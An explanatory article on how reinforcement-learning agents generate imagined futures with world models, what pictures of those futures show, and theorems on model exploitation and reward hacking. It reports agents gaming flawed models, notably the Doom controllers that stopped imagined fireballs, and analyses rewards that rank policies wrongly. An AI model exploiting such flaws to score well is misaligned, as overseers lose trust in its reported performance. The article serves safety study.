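# Imagined futures in reinforcement learning and their use in AI safety

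## What an imagined future is and what a picture of one can show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Many agents learn only from what happens when they act. Others also learn a world model, usually a neural network, which predicts what comes next if the agent takes a given action. Running the model many steps ahead generates an imagined future without the agent acting in the real world, and a person can often view that future as a series of images or a video. This could help with AI safety because, if a robot is about to do damage, its world model might predict the damage in a form that a person could see in time to prevent it.

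Whether this works depends on what the images represent, which may be what would really happen, what the agent's model predicts, or the outcome the agent's choice depends on. An image can be accurate about one of these and wrong about another.

### States, rewards and returns

A state is the situation at a given moment. For a household robot, it includes the position of its arm and wheels, the box it has to carry, and the furniture around it. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as turning left or closing its gripper. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number its designers have tied to the task. The agent picks its actions according to its policy, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In current systems, that function is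 usually a neural network.

Training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the sum of the rewards along the way with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. Over three steps:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂

With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if one step later and 8.1 if two steps later.

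A robot seldom has access to the full state. A vase behind the sofa is part of the state but does not appear in the camera's observation. Most world models therefore also keep a running summary of what the agent has seen and done.

### How a model generates a future

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "trajectory" for a sequence of steps in the real environment and "rollout" for a sequence that a model generates. An imagined rollout is therefore a series of future states generated without the agent taking any real steps.

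People use the term "world model" more loosely than this suggests. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow sense, a model that predicts the consequences of chosen actions, from a broad sense that covers anything that generates future states, including video generators that receive no actions. The difference matters a good deal for safety. Suppose a video generator has learned from footage of careful robots that never break a vase. It may well show an intact vase beside a reckless robot too, because vases usually stayed intact in the footage. The paper writes the two kinds of prediction as P(future | history) and P(future | history, do(actions)), where "do" means that someone sets the actions rather than observing which ones tend to occur. Planning needs the second kind. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou,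 Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly does not count a system as a world model if its only merit is that its videos look plausible.

Many world models predict latent states rather than pixels. A network called the encoder compresses the camera image into a latent state, a fairly short list of numbers meant to keep what matters for prediction. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) reduced each frame of a car-racing game to 32 numbers. A second network, the decoder, turns a latent state back into an image, with some detail lost.

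The generic procedure that Oh sets out runs like this:

1. The encoder turns the current observation, together with the summary of the past, into a latent state.
2. The policy picks an action for that latent state. (An agent that wants to compare particular plans can feed in their actions instead.)
3. The model updates its summary and predicts the next latent state. Often it produces a probability distribution and draws a sample from it, so the same start and the same actions can lead to several different futures.
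4. The decoder, if there is one, draws the new latent state as an image.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, with the predicted latent state in place of a real one, for as many steps as the designer has chosen.

No fresh camera image enters after the first step. An early mistake therefore becomes the starting point for everything that follows.

The drawing step is optional, and Oh treats it as a design choice. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent whose decoder learns alongside the rest of the model. Training it to redraw the input keeps the latent states informative, but the policy works on those states and doesn't use the redrawn images. The planning system in *DINO-WM* (2024) has a separately trained decoder that lets people see the predictions but isn't needed for planning. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning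 with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing agent with no decoder. Nothing in MuZero's training requires its hidden states to hold enough information to redraw the board or the screen, so there may be no way, even in principle, to draw the futures it imagines.

### A robot, a box and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a harmful side effect. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over.

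With a world model, this robot can compare two plans of three steps each. In plan A, it takes the box to the far shelf and earns the full reward. In plan B, it sets the box down on a nearer table and earns a smaller reward sooner. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Step | Plan A, as the decoder draws it | Reward | Plan B, as the decoder draws it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot lifts the box and turns towards the shelf | 0 | The robot lifts the box and turns towards the table | 0 |
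| 2 | The robot cuts the corner and the vase tips over | 0 | The box stands on the table | 6 |
| 3 | The box stands on the shelf, the vase lies in pieces | 10 | The robot waits | 0 |
| Return | | 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 | | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |

The robot picks plan A because its return is 8.1, higher than the other plan's 5.4. The images show the broken vase, but the returns don't count it, so only someone who sees the images has a reason to object.

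The vase does not affect either plan's return. If the discount is below 0.6, plan B has the higher return, because plan A's larger reward loses too much value by arriving later. The vase then survives, but only by accident. The designers could protect it deliberately by subtracting a penalty at the step where it falls. With a discount of 0.9, plan A's return would then be 8.1 minus 0.9 times the penalty, so any penalty above 3 would make plan B's return higher. But Amodei and colleagues point out that a room contains many things a robot could ruin, from the walls to the electrical sockets, and nobody may be able to list them all in advance. A person can notice a broken vase in a picture without such a list, but only if they look and the picture includes the vase.

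### What the picture might be telling the viewer

Say the screen shows plan A as in the table. A viewer could draw three separate conclusions from it.

One is about the world: if the robot carried out these three actions, the vase would break. For a model that supports decisions, Yu and colleagues think this the most informative thing to ask about. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, state exactly what it would take for a latent model to get it right, and call a model that meets the condition faithful. Start from a real state. Either let the real action happen and encode the result, or encode the state first and let the model predict the effect of the same action. In a faithful model both routes end at the same latent state:

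encode(world(state, action)) = model(encode(state), action)

The encoding also has to preserve the state of the environment. Otherwise, a model could pass by encoding nothing. If the latent state omits the vase, for example, the two routes will agree perfectly even though both leave the vase out.

A viewer might instead conclude that the model's latent states represent a broken vase. This can be true even if the real vase would have survived. But the decoder is a network that makes its own errors, so the conclusion can be false even when the picture looks convincing. To guard against such errors, *Valdi* (2026) trained each decoder on latent states from runs of the same model whose predictions it would draw, so that it would not have to decode kinds of latent states that were absent from its training.

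The last conclusion is that the robot chose plan A because of what the picture shows. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for such claims. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would no longer want the fire if he were guaranteed the money without it, so he intended to get the money. But he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect that he foresaw.

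The numbers already given are enough to apply the test to the robot. If the vase is guaranteed to break under plan B as well, plan B still returns 5.4 and the robot still prefers plan A. If the box is also guaranteed to reach the far shelf at step three under plan B, plan B returns at least 8.1 and the robot no longer has a reason to prefer plan A. The robot's choice therefore depends on the box reaching the shelf and not on the vase breaking.

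That result helps predict what the robot will do tomorrow, because a robot whose choice depends only on the shelf will drive through whatever stands in the corner. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to save this vase, since the vase breaks either way.

### How the answers come apart

The most familiar gap is between the model and the world. Perhaps the robot's training data contained only heavy vases, so the model predicts that this lighter one will wobble but stay upright. The decoder draws that prediction correctly, a person approves the plan, and the vase breaks. If such an error raises a plan's predicted return, the planner may choose the plan because of the error, which is called model exploitation.

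A picture can also misrepresent what the model predicts. Suppose nothing in training made the vase relevant, so the latent state does not encode it. The decoder was trained on thousands of images of this room, nearly all with a vase on the stand, so it adds one to the picture. A viewer would think the model predicts that the vase survives, when it has made no prediction about the vase.

A picture can also be right about the model and still be a poor guide to the robot's choice or its later behaviour. DreamerV3 learns its policy from imagined rollouts, but when it acts, it takes its actions straight from the policy network without looking ahead. A rollout generated at that point shows what the model predicts, but it played no part in choosing the action. An agent that does plan may carry out only the first part of its plan and then plan again. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026)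 describes how such an agent can keep approaching the goal but putting off its arrival, if every plan reaches the goal at its last step and every new plan resets the deadline. Even with a flawless model, each imagined rollout would show the box on the shelf, but the box might never get there.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, discuss a subtler version. Many agents store, for each state and action, a single learned number that estimates the return to come, based on the futures they met in training. If the robot learned its numbers in a building where the corner was always clear, those numbers may still reflect a clear corner after the world model has adapted to the new room. Running the model forward then produces a future with a vase in it, but the robot's choice is based on futures without one.

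The same distinction arises in research on robots that put their reasoning into words. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) counts a policy as mechanistically faithful only if the steps of its stated reasoning are causal mediators of the action, meaning that the action comes about through them. This standard can also apply to imagined futures. If changing the predicted outcome inside the agent left the action the same, the picture of that outcome would not explain the action.

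### The agent's own model and a separate evaluator

So far the robot has used its own world model, either to plan or as the place where it learned its policy. Testers can also generate futures with a separate model that the robot uses for neither purpose. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) did this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They took the video generator Veo 2 and trained it further on robot recordings, so that it could take camera images and a sequence of robot poses and generate the frames that would follow. The policies they tested had learned from recordings of robots that people controlled remotely. In a test, the policy receives generated frames and outputs movements, and the video model generates what the cameras would see next. This loop runs for eight seconds, and then a person marks success or failure.

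We call this arrangement a separate evaluator model. If its video shows the robot knocking over a vase, the robot's movements come from the policy and the falling vase comes from the evaluator. If the evaluator is accurate, the video is good evidence of what would happen in the room, but it is no evidence that the robot predicted the fall or took it into account, because the policy and the evaluator share no computation. Testers could replace the evaluator with one that draws the vase as unbreakable without changing the policy.

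Testers can still use an evaluator to learn something about the policy's reasons. They can remove the vase from the generated scene, or put it somewhere else, and see whether the robot moves differently. Ward and colleagues use roughly this approach to define a version of intention that an observer can assess from behaviour alone, assuming that the agent adapts optimally to such changes. The evidence is how the actions vary from scene to scene, and the outcome shown in any single video adds nothing to it.

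The agent's own model is more closely connected to the agent's choice, but it is not necessarily more accurate about the world, because it lacks whatever the agent failed to learn. If the robot never learned that glass breaks, neither its plan nor the picture of its plan will show that risk. An evaluator trained on other data might predict it.

### What safety work wants from these pictures

A safety engineer needs more than predictions. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) describes safety assurance as justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe in its intended setting, and observes that world models usually leave out the assumptions and limits behind that confidence. For example, a predicted image of a broken vase does not include the rule that broken vases are unacceptable, or show how dark the room can get before the camera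 image is too unreliable to start a rollout from.

Within those limits, researchers have used imagined futures in four ways. First, a person looks at a rollout and rates, corrects or forbids the behaviour before the agent acts. Second, the agent itself uses predicted consequences to avoid harmful or irreversible states, which *From Perception to Action* (2026) describes as essential for agents in physical space. Third, generated states are meant to explain the agent's decisions to a viewer. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses images to show what the surroundings would have had to look like for the agent to act as the user expected. Fourth, an evaluator model stands in for the real environment, so that testers can look for failures that would be slow, expensive or dangerous to provoke on a physical robot.

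## How agents generate imagined futures and act on them

Agents differ mainly in when they use imagined futures. Some, like DreamerV3, learn from imagined futures during training and then act without generating any. Others generate new futures before every action, and only these agents have a plan that someone could check before the agent acts.

### An agent trained inside its own dream

The agent that Ha and Schmidhuber built in 2018 has three parts. The encoder compresses each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, z. The predictor is a recurrent network, which means that it carries a running summary, h, from one step to the next. It takes z, h and the chosen action and predicts the next z. Its output is a mixture of several bell curves rather than a single guess, so it can represent distinct possibilities, such as a monster that fires and a monster that doesn't. The controller,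 which picks the action, is only a weighted sum:

action = W × [z, h] + b

For a car-racing game, Ha and Schmidhuber used an encoder and decoder with 4.3 million parameters in total, a predictor with 422,000 and a controller with 867. The controller was small enough to train by evolution, which meant repeatedly scoring many candidate settings and creating new ones near the best.

The racing agent learned to drive in the actual game and generated no rollouts while driving, but prediction still helped it. A controller that received only z averaged 632 points, while one that also received h averaged 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. The predictor makes its forecasts from h, so h contains information about what will probably come next.

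The other experiment trained a controller entirely in imagination. In a scene from the shooting game Doom, the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the encoder and predictor on them. This predictor also learned to forecast whether the agent would die in the next frame, so it could replace the whole game during training. The controller trained inside the predictor, using only latent states, and then played the actual game.

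Some early controllers learned to cheat by moving in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, which no move can do in the actual game. The predictor had learned only from random play, and the controllers found situations in which its predictions were wrong. They also had access to the predictor's hidden state, h. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this access to letting a player see the game engine's internal memory. Exploiting a predictor's errors in this way is called model exploitation, and other researchers have since analysed it mathematically.

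The remedy was to make the dream less predictable. A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness goes into drawing the next z from the predicted distribution. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 actual games:

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
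| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired, so almost any controller survived the dream. A controller trained there scored worse in the actual game than random play, which scores 210. As the temperature rose to 1.15, scores in the dream fell and scores in the game rose. Choosing by dream score alone would have selected the controller that did worst in the game.

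Pictures would have been more useful here, because the decoder can render the dream as images, and anyone who knows Doom would notice fireballs disappearing in mid-air. But the decoder also drew the wrong number of monsters, and the controller still performed well in the actual game. A viewer therefore has to work out which visible mistakes affect the outcome.

### Learning from rollouts that nobody has to see

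DreamerV3 also learns its policy in imagination, but its world model keeps learning from new experience while the agent acts. The latent state again has two parts: the running summary h, and z, a set of discrete variables that the model draws at random, rather like a row of dice. Hafner and colleagues divide the world model into six components:

| Component | Input | Output | What it learns to match |
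|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | Previous h, z and action | New h | Whatever helps to predict the next z |
| Encoder | h and the current image | z | A z that is informative but also predictable |
| Dynamics predictor | h alone | A guess at z | The encoder's z |
| Reward predictor | h and z | Reward | The recorded reward |
| Continuation predictor | h and z | Chance that the episode goes on | Whether it did go on |
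| Decoder | h and z | Image | The recorded image |

The dynamics predictor makes dreaming possible. While the agent acts in its environment, the encoder computes z from the camera image. In a dream there is no image, so the model uses the dynamics predictor's estimate of z.

Training pulls the guess towards the encoder's z and, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the encoder's z towards the guess. The second pull makes the future easier to predict, but it also pushes the encoder to leave out anything unpredictable. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch off both pulls once the two distributions are close enough. Even with a decoder to train, leaving out a small object such as a vase barely raises the training loss if the object changes few pixels and never affects the reward.

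The policy, which they call the actor, learns together with a critic, a network that estimates the return to come. One round of practice goes like this:

1. The model takes a latent state from recorded experience as its starting point.
2. The actor picks an action, and the model predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues. This repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps.
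3. For each step, the algorithm computes a target return, which is the predicted reward plus a discounted blend of the critic's own estimate and the target for the following step.
4. The critic learns to predict these targets. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that did better than the critic expected and less likely to repeat those that did worse, with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied.

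The discount factor is 0.997. If the reward were the same at every step, the first 16 steps would make up less than 5% of the return, and the critic's estimate would supply the rest. A person who watched the whole rollout would therefore see only a small part of what the actor learns to pursue.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that the policy learns from latent states rather than pixels, but people can still use the decoder to view the imagined states as images. Given five images and a full list of actions, DreamerV3 predicted the next 45 frames of a walk through a maze and of a four-legged robot's movements.

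The decoder does affect the agent indirectly, because its errors shape the latent states during training. When Hafner and colleagues removed this influence, performance across 14 tasks fell sharply. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes a variant that learns by predicting its own next internal representation instead of reconstructing its input. A separate decoder is trained only for visualisation and has no influence on the rest of the agent. Because the latent states weren't trained for reconstruction, that decoder's pictures depend on whatever information the states happen to contain.

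### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings alone

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, which no earlier agent had done without human examples or a specially designed series of lessons. But it needed up to 100 million steps in the game. A robot that learned this way would make its early mistakes on real objects. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) attempted the same task without letting their agent practice in the game. The agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing with mouse and keyboard.

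It learned in three phases. First, one network learned to compress frames and reconstruct them, and a larger one learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. Next, the larger network gained two more outputs: a policy that copies the human players on a given task, and a reward model that detects when the task is complete. Finally, the policy trained in imagined rollouts that started from recorded moments, with a penalty that kept the policy close to the version that had copied the human players.

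Dreamer 4 generates its compressed frames by a form of diffusion. Like most image and video generators, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in several passes. It needs only four passes, while such models typically take 64 or more, so it can run at 21 frames per second on a single graphics processor.

Two of its design choices affect whether the predictions follow the agent's actions. The frame predictor has no access to the task. If it had, it could learn that players who were looking for a diamond tended to find one, and then predict a diamond whatever the agent did. The team also trained the policy on extra clips of successful play but did not train the frame predictor on them, because they would have made its predictions too optimistic.

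Across 1,000 hour-long episodes in the actual game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate is low, but finding one takes an experienced player about 24,000 actions. Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, further trained only to imitate the recordings, made the pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

The team also tested the world model by letting a person play inside it. Starting from a single frame, the player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks of a wall, the earlier model would fill in large structures that nobody had built, predicting what usually happens rather than following what the player did.

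The model needed little labeled data to learn what actions do. With action labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it achieved 85% of the gain in accuracy that the full set of labels gave on one measure of image quality, and all of it on another. Its memory is a bigger limitation. It can use only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause. If a robot's world model had the same limit, a vase could vanish from its predictions while the robot looked away.

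### Generated video as a place to train robots

Robots need to predict how cloth, hinges and slipping objects will move, and several groups now train robot policies inside diffusion models that generate camera images. In *World4RL*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with a policy trained to imitate 50 demonstrations of each task. They trained a diffusion model to predict the next image from the last few images and actions, and a classifier to recognise success in an image, then froze both. At each practice step, the policy receives a generated image and chooses an action, the diffusion model generates the next image, and the classifier gives a reward if it detects success.

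Here the policy takes the images themselves as input, so a person can watch the same frames it learned from. The reward still depends on the classifier, which might accept an image that a person would reject.

Demonstrations alone would teach such a model mostly what success looks like. Jiang and colleagues therefore added the policy's own attempts, including failures, and some random movements to the training data. In one example, a simulated robot fails to pull a cup towards it. Their model reproduced the failure, while three other video models showed the robot succeeding. They also limited how widely the policy could vary its actions during practice, to keep it near situations the model had learned about. Without that limit, results were worse and less stable.

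On six simulated tasks, average success rose from 51.5% to 67.5%. On six tasks with a real robot arm, the trained policy succeeded in 112 of 120 trials, or 93.3%. The paper reports 68.3% for the policy before this training, but its per-task counts add up to 72 of 120, or 60%. A stronger imitation method with no world model reached 88.3%, six fewer successes than World4RL. Training in imagination clearly improved the original policy, but its advantage over the stronger imitation method was small on the real-robot tasks.

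The gains were larger in Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, where the tasks were harder: sorting bricks from a moving conveyor belt, packing a backpack and closing a box. Their video model predicts what several cameras would see during a short burst of movement. A separate value model then rates how close each frame is to completing the task, and the burst receives the score

advantage = average value of the predicted frames − value of the current frame

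This avoids imagining the task all the way to its end. RISE chains at most two bursts before starting again from a recorded frame, because errors build up in longer videos.

| Task | Imitation only | Best other method | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick sorting | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Backpack packing | 30% | 50% | 85% |
| Box closing | 35% | 60% | 95% |

Further runs on the brick task suggest why it worked. The full system sorted all the bricks in 70% of these trials. The rate fell to 35% when the value model had learned only to estimate progress, without learning from the difference between successful and failed attempts. Real recordings were also essential. In runs that varied the data mix, success fell from 50% when recordings made up 60% of the training data to 5% when they made up 10%.

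RISE uses its world model only during training, so the trained robot generates no video while it works. Yang and colleagues warn that the model can still produce physically implausible results in rare situations, and these situations are often where accuracy matters most in a safety test that uses generated video.

### Planning before each action

Model-predictive control, a method that engineers have used since the 1970s, generates new futures every time the agent acts:

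1. Encode the current observation as a latent state.
2. Propose several sequences of actions, each a few steps long.
3. Run the world model on each sequence and add up the predicted rewards, plus an estimate of the return after the last step.
4. Improve the sequences and score them again.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the result, and return to step 1.

Many systems improve their action sequences by testing a large number of them. TD-MPC2, a widely used agent for simulated robots, tries 512 three-step sequences in each of six rounds, which takes 9,216 evaluations of the world model for each action the agent takes. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reduced this to 15. Its planner takes five sequences from a trained policy and adjusts each one once. Because the world model is a neural network, the planner can calculate how a small change to each action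 would alter the predicted return, and it changes the actions in the direction that raises the return.

A planner like this can exploit errors in its model, just as the Doom controllers did. Dream-MPC therefore subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score. Several value networks estimate the return, and the penalty grows as their estimates diverge. Estimates of 2, 10 and 18 lead to a much larger penalty than estimates of 9, 10 and 11, although both sets average 10. The penalty doesn't account for errors that all the networks share.

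Spieler and Behnke tested the planner on 24 simulated control tasks. It raised the average score of BMPC, an agent whose policy had learned by imitating a planner, by 20.5%. When added to TD-MPC2, it improved on the policy alone but did worse than brute-force search, because TD-MPC2's policy produced poorer starting points. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to run, the score dropped from 531 to 7 when the starting points came from random sampling instead of the policy, even with 512 of them. Planning also hurt performance on a button-pressing task, where BMPC's policy succeeded every time by itself but only 67% of the time with the planner. Looking further ahead lowered some scores too, possibly because the model was less accurate beyond the horizon it had trained on.

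In this design, the imagined future helps determine the action. But the rollout is only three steps long, and a single number represents everything after that. The agent can choose a plan because of that number, and a video of the three steps wouldn't show why. TD-MPC2's world model also has no decoder, so someone would have to train one to produce a video.

### Planning in states that have no picture

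MuZero also plans without generating images, but it looks much further ahead. It encodes the board or screen as a hidden state, then builds a tree of possible futures from it. In each pass, it follows promising actions down the tree, uses its model to add one new state, estimates that state's value and updates the estimates along the path. It makes 800 passes per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, then favours the action it explored most often.

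Schrittwieser and colleagues train the hidden states to predict only the reward, the value and the action that the search would choose. Two positions that look different can therefore share a hidden state if the same predictions hold for both. For example, a robot that gets no reward for protecting vases could use the same hidden state for a room with an intact vase and a room with a broken one.

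This was enough for MuZero to match or slightly exceed AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It also played Atari games well without search, choosing each move with a single pass through its policy network. So search may add little to what the policy has already learned, even in an agent built to plan.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) added a decoder to MuZero and trained the two jointly on five games. Playing strength changed little overall. In Go and the similar board game Gomoku, the decoder drew familiar positions accurately, and its pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves before they blurred. The Atari pictures were worse. In Breakout, the decoder left out the ball even when drawing the current screen, which required no prediction, yet the agent averaged 359 points, compared with 383 for a version without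 a decoder. The Atari pictures got much worse beyond five imagined steps, the number MuZero predicts during training.

An agent can therefore play well even when the picture decoded from its hidden state lacks the most important object on the screen. The hidden state may encode the ball's position in a form the decoder failed to learn, or the agent may rely on other cues, and the picture doesn't show which. Training the decoder jointly with the agent also changes the hidden states, so these pictures come from a modified MuZero.

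### Predictions in text

Agents built on language models can predict the consequences of their actions in words, such as the next web page or the output of a command. Wolfe, in *Agentic World Models*, describes ECHO, a training method for agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't use the terminal's output to update the model, but ECHO also trains the model to predict that output, so the model learns something even from a failed attempt. On a hard set of terminal tasks, ECHO doubled the success rate of some models. Giving prediction too much weight made agents drift towards commands whose output was easy to predict. Wolfe also describes PaW, a related method for other kinds of agents, and notes that an agent trained with it takes no extra step when it acts. Its ability to predict may shape its choices, but it doesn't write out a forecast for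 someone to read unless its designers add that step.

### Which of these futures a person can view

In these examples, the imagined futures that robots and game-playing agents generate during training are the easiest to watch. Most of the agents that imagine before every action do so in latent states with no decoder. DINO-WM is an exception, a planner with a separately trained decoder.

| Design | What the model generates | What uses it, and when | Can a person view it? |
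|---|---|---|---|
| Doom agent | Latent states and the chance of dying | The controller, in training | Yes, through a decoder |
| DreamerV3 | Latent states and rewards | Actor and critic, in training | Yes, through a decoder that the policy doesn't use |
| Dreamer 4 | Compressed video frames and rewards | The policy, in training | Yes, and a person can play inside it |
| World4RL and RISE | Camera images | The policy and a scoring network, in training | Yes, directly |
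| Dream-MPC with TD-MPC2 | Three latent states, with rewards and values | The planner, before each action | Not without an added decoder |
| MuZero | Hidden states, rewards, values and likely moves | The tree search, before each action | Not without an added decoder, and then only partly |
| ECHO | Terminal output as text | The language model, in training | Yes, if someone has the model write it out |

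## What has been proved about trusting and reading imagined futures

Someone watching an agent's imagined future must decide whether to trust the model that produced it and whether the agent's choice depends on what it shows. Researchers have proved theorems on both questions, mostly for idealised environments with a finite number of states. In these environments, they can state exactly when a model misleads a planner and what someone can infer from an agent's learned values.

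### When a model reverses the order of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general definition of model exploitation, the problem that arose with the Doom controllers. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the model and reality rank in opposite orders:

J_reality(π) > J_reality(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

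Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. Route A follows a road and is worth 8. Route B crosses an old bridge and is worth 10 if the bridge holds and 0 if it doesn't. The bridge holds with probability 0.6 in reality and 0.9 in the robot's model.

| | Route A | Route B | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| In reality | 8 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | A |
| In the model | 8 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | B |

A robot that plans with this model takes the bridge and loses 2 on average. Watching the model's rollouts would do little to reveal this, because the only error is in how often the bridge holds. About nine in ten rollouts would show a safe crossing, and each of those videos could be realistic, since bridges often do hold. Unlike the vanishing fireballs in Doom, a safe crossing doesn't break any rules of the environment.

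The definition depends on the order of the returns, not on the size of the model's error. If the model gave the bridge a 0.7 chance, it would be off by ten percentage points, but route B would be worth 7 and the robot would still take the road. If the true chance were 0.79 and the model's were 0.81, the error would be only two points, but the order would flip because the model would value route B at 8.1 instead of 7.9. Choosing route B would then lower the robot's expected return by only 0.1.

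The definition also ignores harms that the reward leaves out. The box-carrying robot's vase-breaking plan doesn't count as exploitation, because a perfect model would also rank it first.

### Why large sets of policies always contain a reversal

A policy can also mix the two routes, taking the bridge with some probability p. Its return is 8 − 2p in reality and 8 + p in the model, so increasing p lowers the real return while raising the model's. For example, increasing p from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the real return from 7.4 to 7.2 and raises the model's from 8.3 to 8.4.

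The main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends this to any environment with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, which means that the set includes some policy along with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does. (The theorem sets aside the case where the model or reality gives every policy the same return.)

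The theorem shows that on large policy sets, a model that gets a tie wrong also reverses some other pair, even though two rankings can in general differ in their ties without putting any pair in opposite orders. This rules out a cautious model that sometimes rates two policies as equal when one is better, but never puts the worse one ahead.

The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality, the two returns rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, the two rankings must agree everywhere. This follows because the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values in one small region determine its values elsewhere.

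Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem also holds for the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best return, however small the margin, and for policies that almost always take the same action in each state. It proves only that a reversed pair of policies exists. The agent might never compare the two, and the difference between them might be tiny.

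### Rewriting exploitation as reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a parallel definition for reward hacking, in which the environment stays the same and the reward function changes. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper proves the corresponding theorem for rewards on policy sets that contain an open subset.

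Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking by keeping the real environment and inventing a new reward for whatever the favoured policy does more often than the other one. For the delivery robot, the new reward would be for crossing the bridge, whether or not the bridge holds. Someone who sees only that the robot heads for the bridge therefore can't tell whether it has a reward for crossing or overestimates how often the bridge holds. The robot's imagined rollouts could help to settle this if they show how often it expects the bridge to hold.

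The reverse construction isn't always possible. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing a red button and another rewards pressing a blue one, and neither reward depends on where the agent is. The two functions rank "always red" and "always blue" in opposite orders, but no error about where the agent will end up could produce that reversal.

The two problems also differ for finite sets of policies. A safe substitute reward always exists, apart from a minor exception. For example, if three routes are really worth 8, 6 and 2, a cruder reward that scores them 1, 1 and 0 loses some information but never ranks a worse route above a better one. World models have no such general guarantee. The counterexample in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has three policies: one earns a reward at every step wherever it goes, one never earns any, and the third always falls in between. Every possible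 model ranks these three correctly, so no cruder but safe model exists.

Nothing goes wrong in that counterexample, so it doesn't prove that finite sets are dangerous. A person choosing between two displayed plans is dealing with a finite set, and the model may well rank them correctly. But nobody has found a simple condition that guarantees a correct ranking, and the paper leaves the question open.

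### How errors build up over a rollout

The size of a model's errors also limits how far a policy's return in the model can differ from its return in reality. The standard result is the simulation lemma, from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Lobel and Parr proved the tightest possible version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

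Let δ (delta) be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next state, over all states and actions. If δ is 0.02, the model's prediction for the next step always overlaps with reality by at least 98%. At each later step, at least 98% of the remaining overlap survives, so after t steps

overlap ≥ (1 − δ)^t

After 50 steps this gives a minimum overlap of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The real overlap may be much higher, because different mistakes can lead back to the same state.

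This also limits how wrong the model can be about a particular event. The probability of any event at step t can differ between the model and reality by at most one minus the overlap, which is 5.9 percentage points after three steps. If the model gives a 1% chance that the vase is broken by then, the real chance is below 7%, provided that the model's states include the vase. After 50 steps the difference could be 64 points, so the same prediction would be of little use for estimating the real chance.

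Adding up the possible differences over the whole future gives Lobel and Parr's bound. For rewards between 0 and 1 that the model predicts correctly, it is

|J_reality − J_model| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

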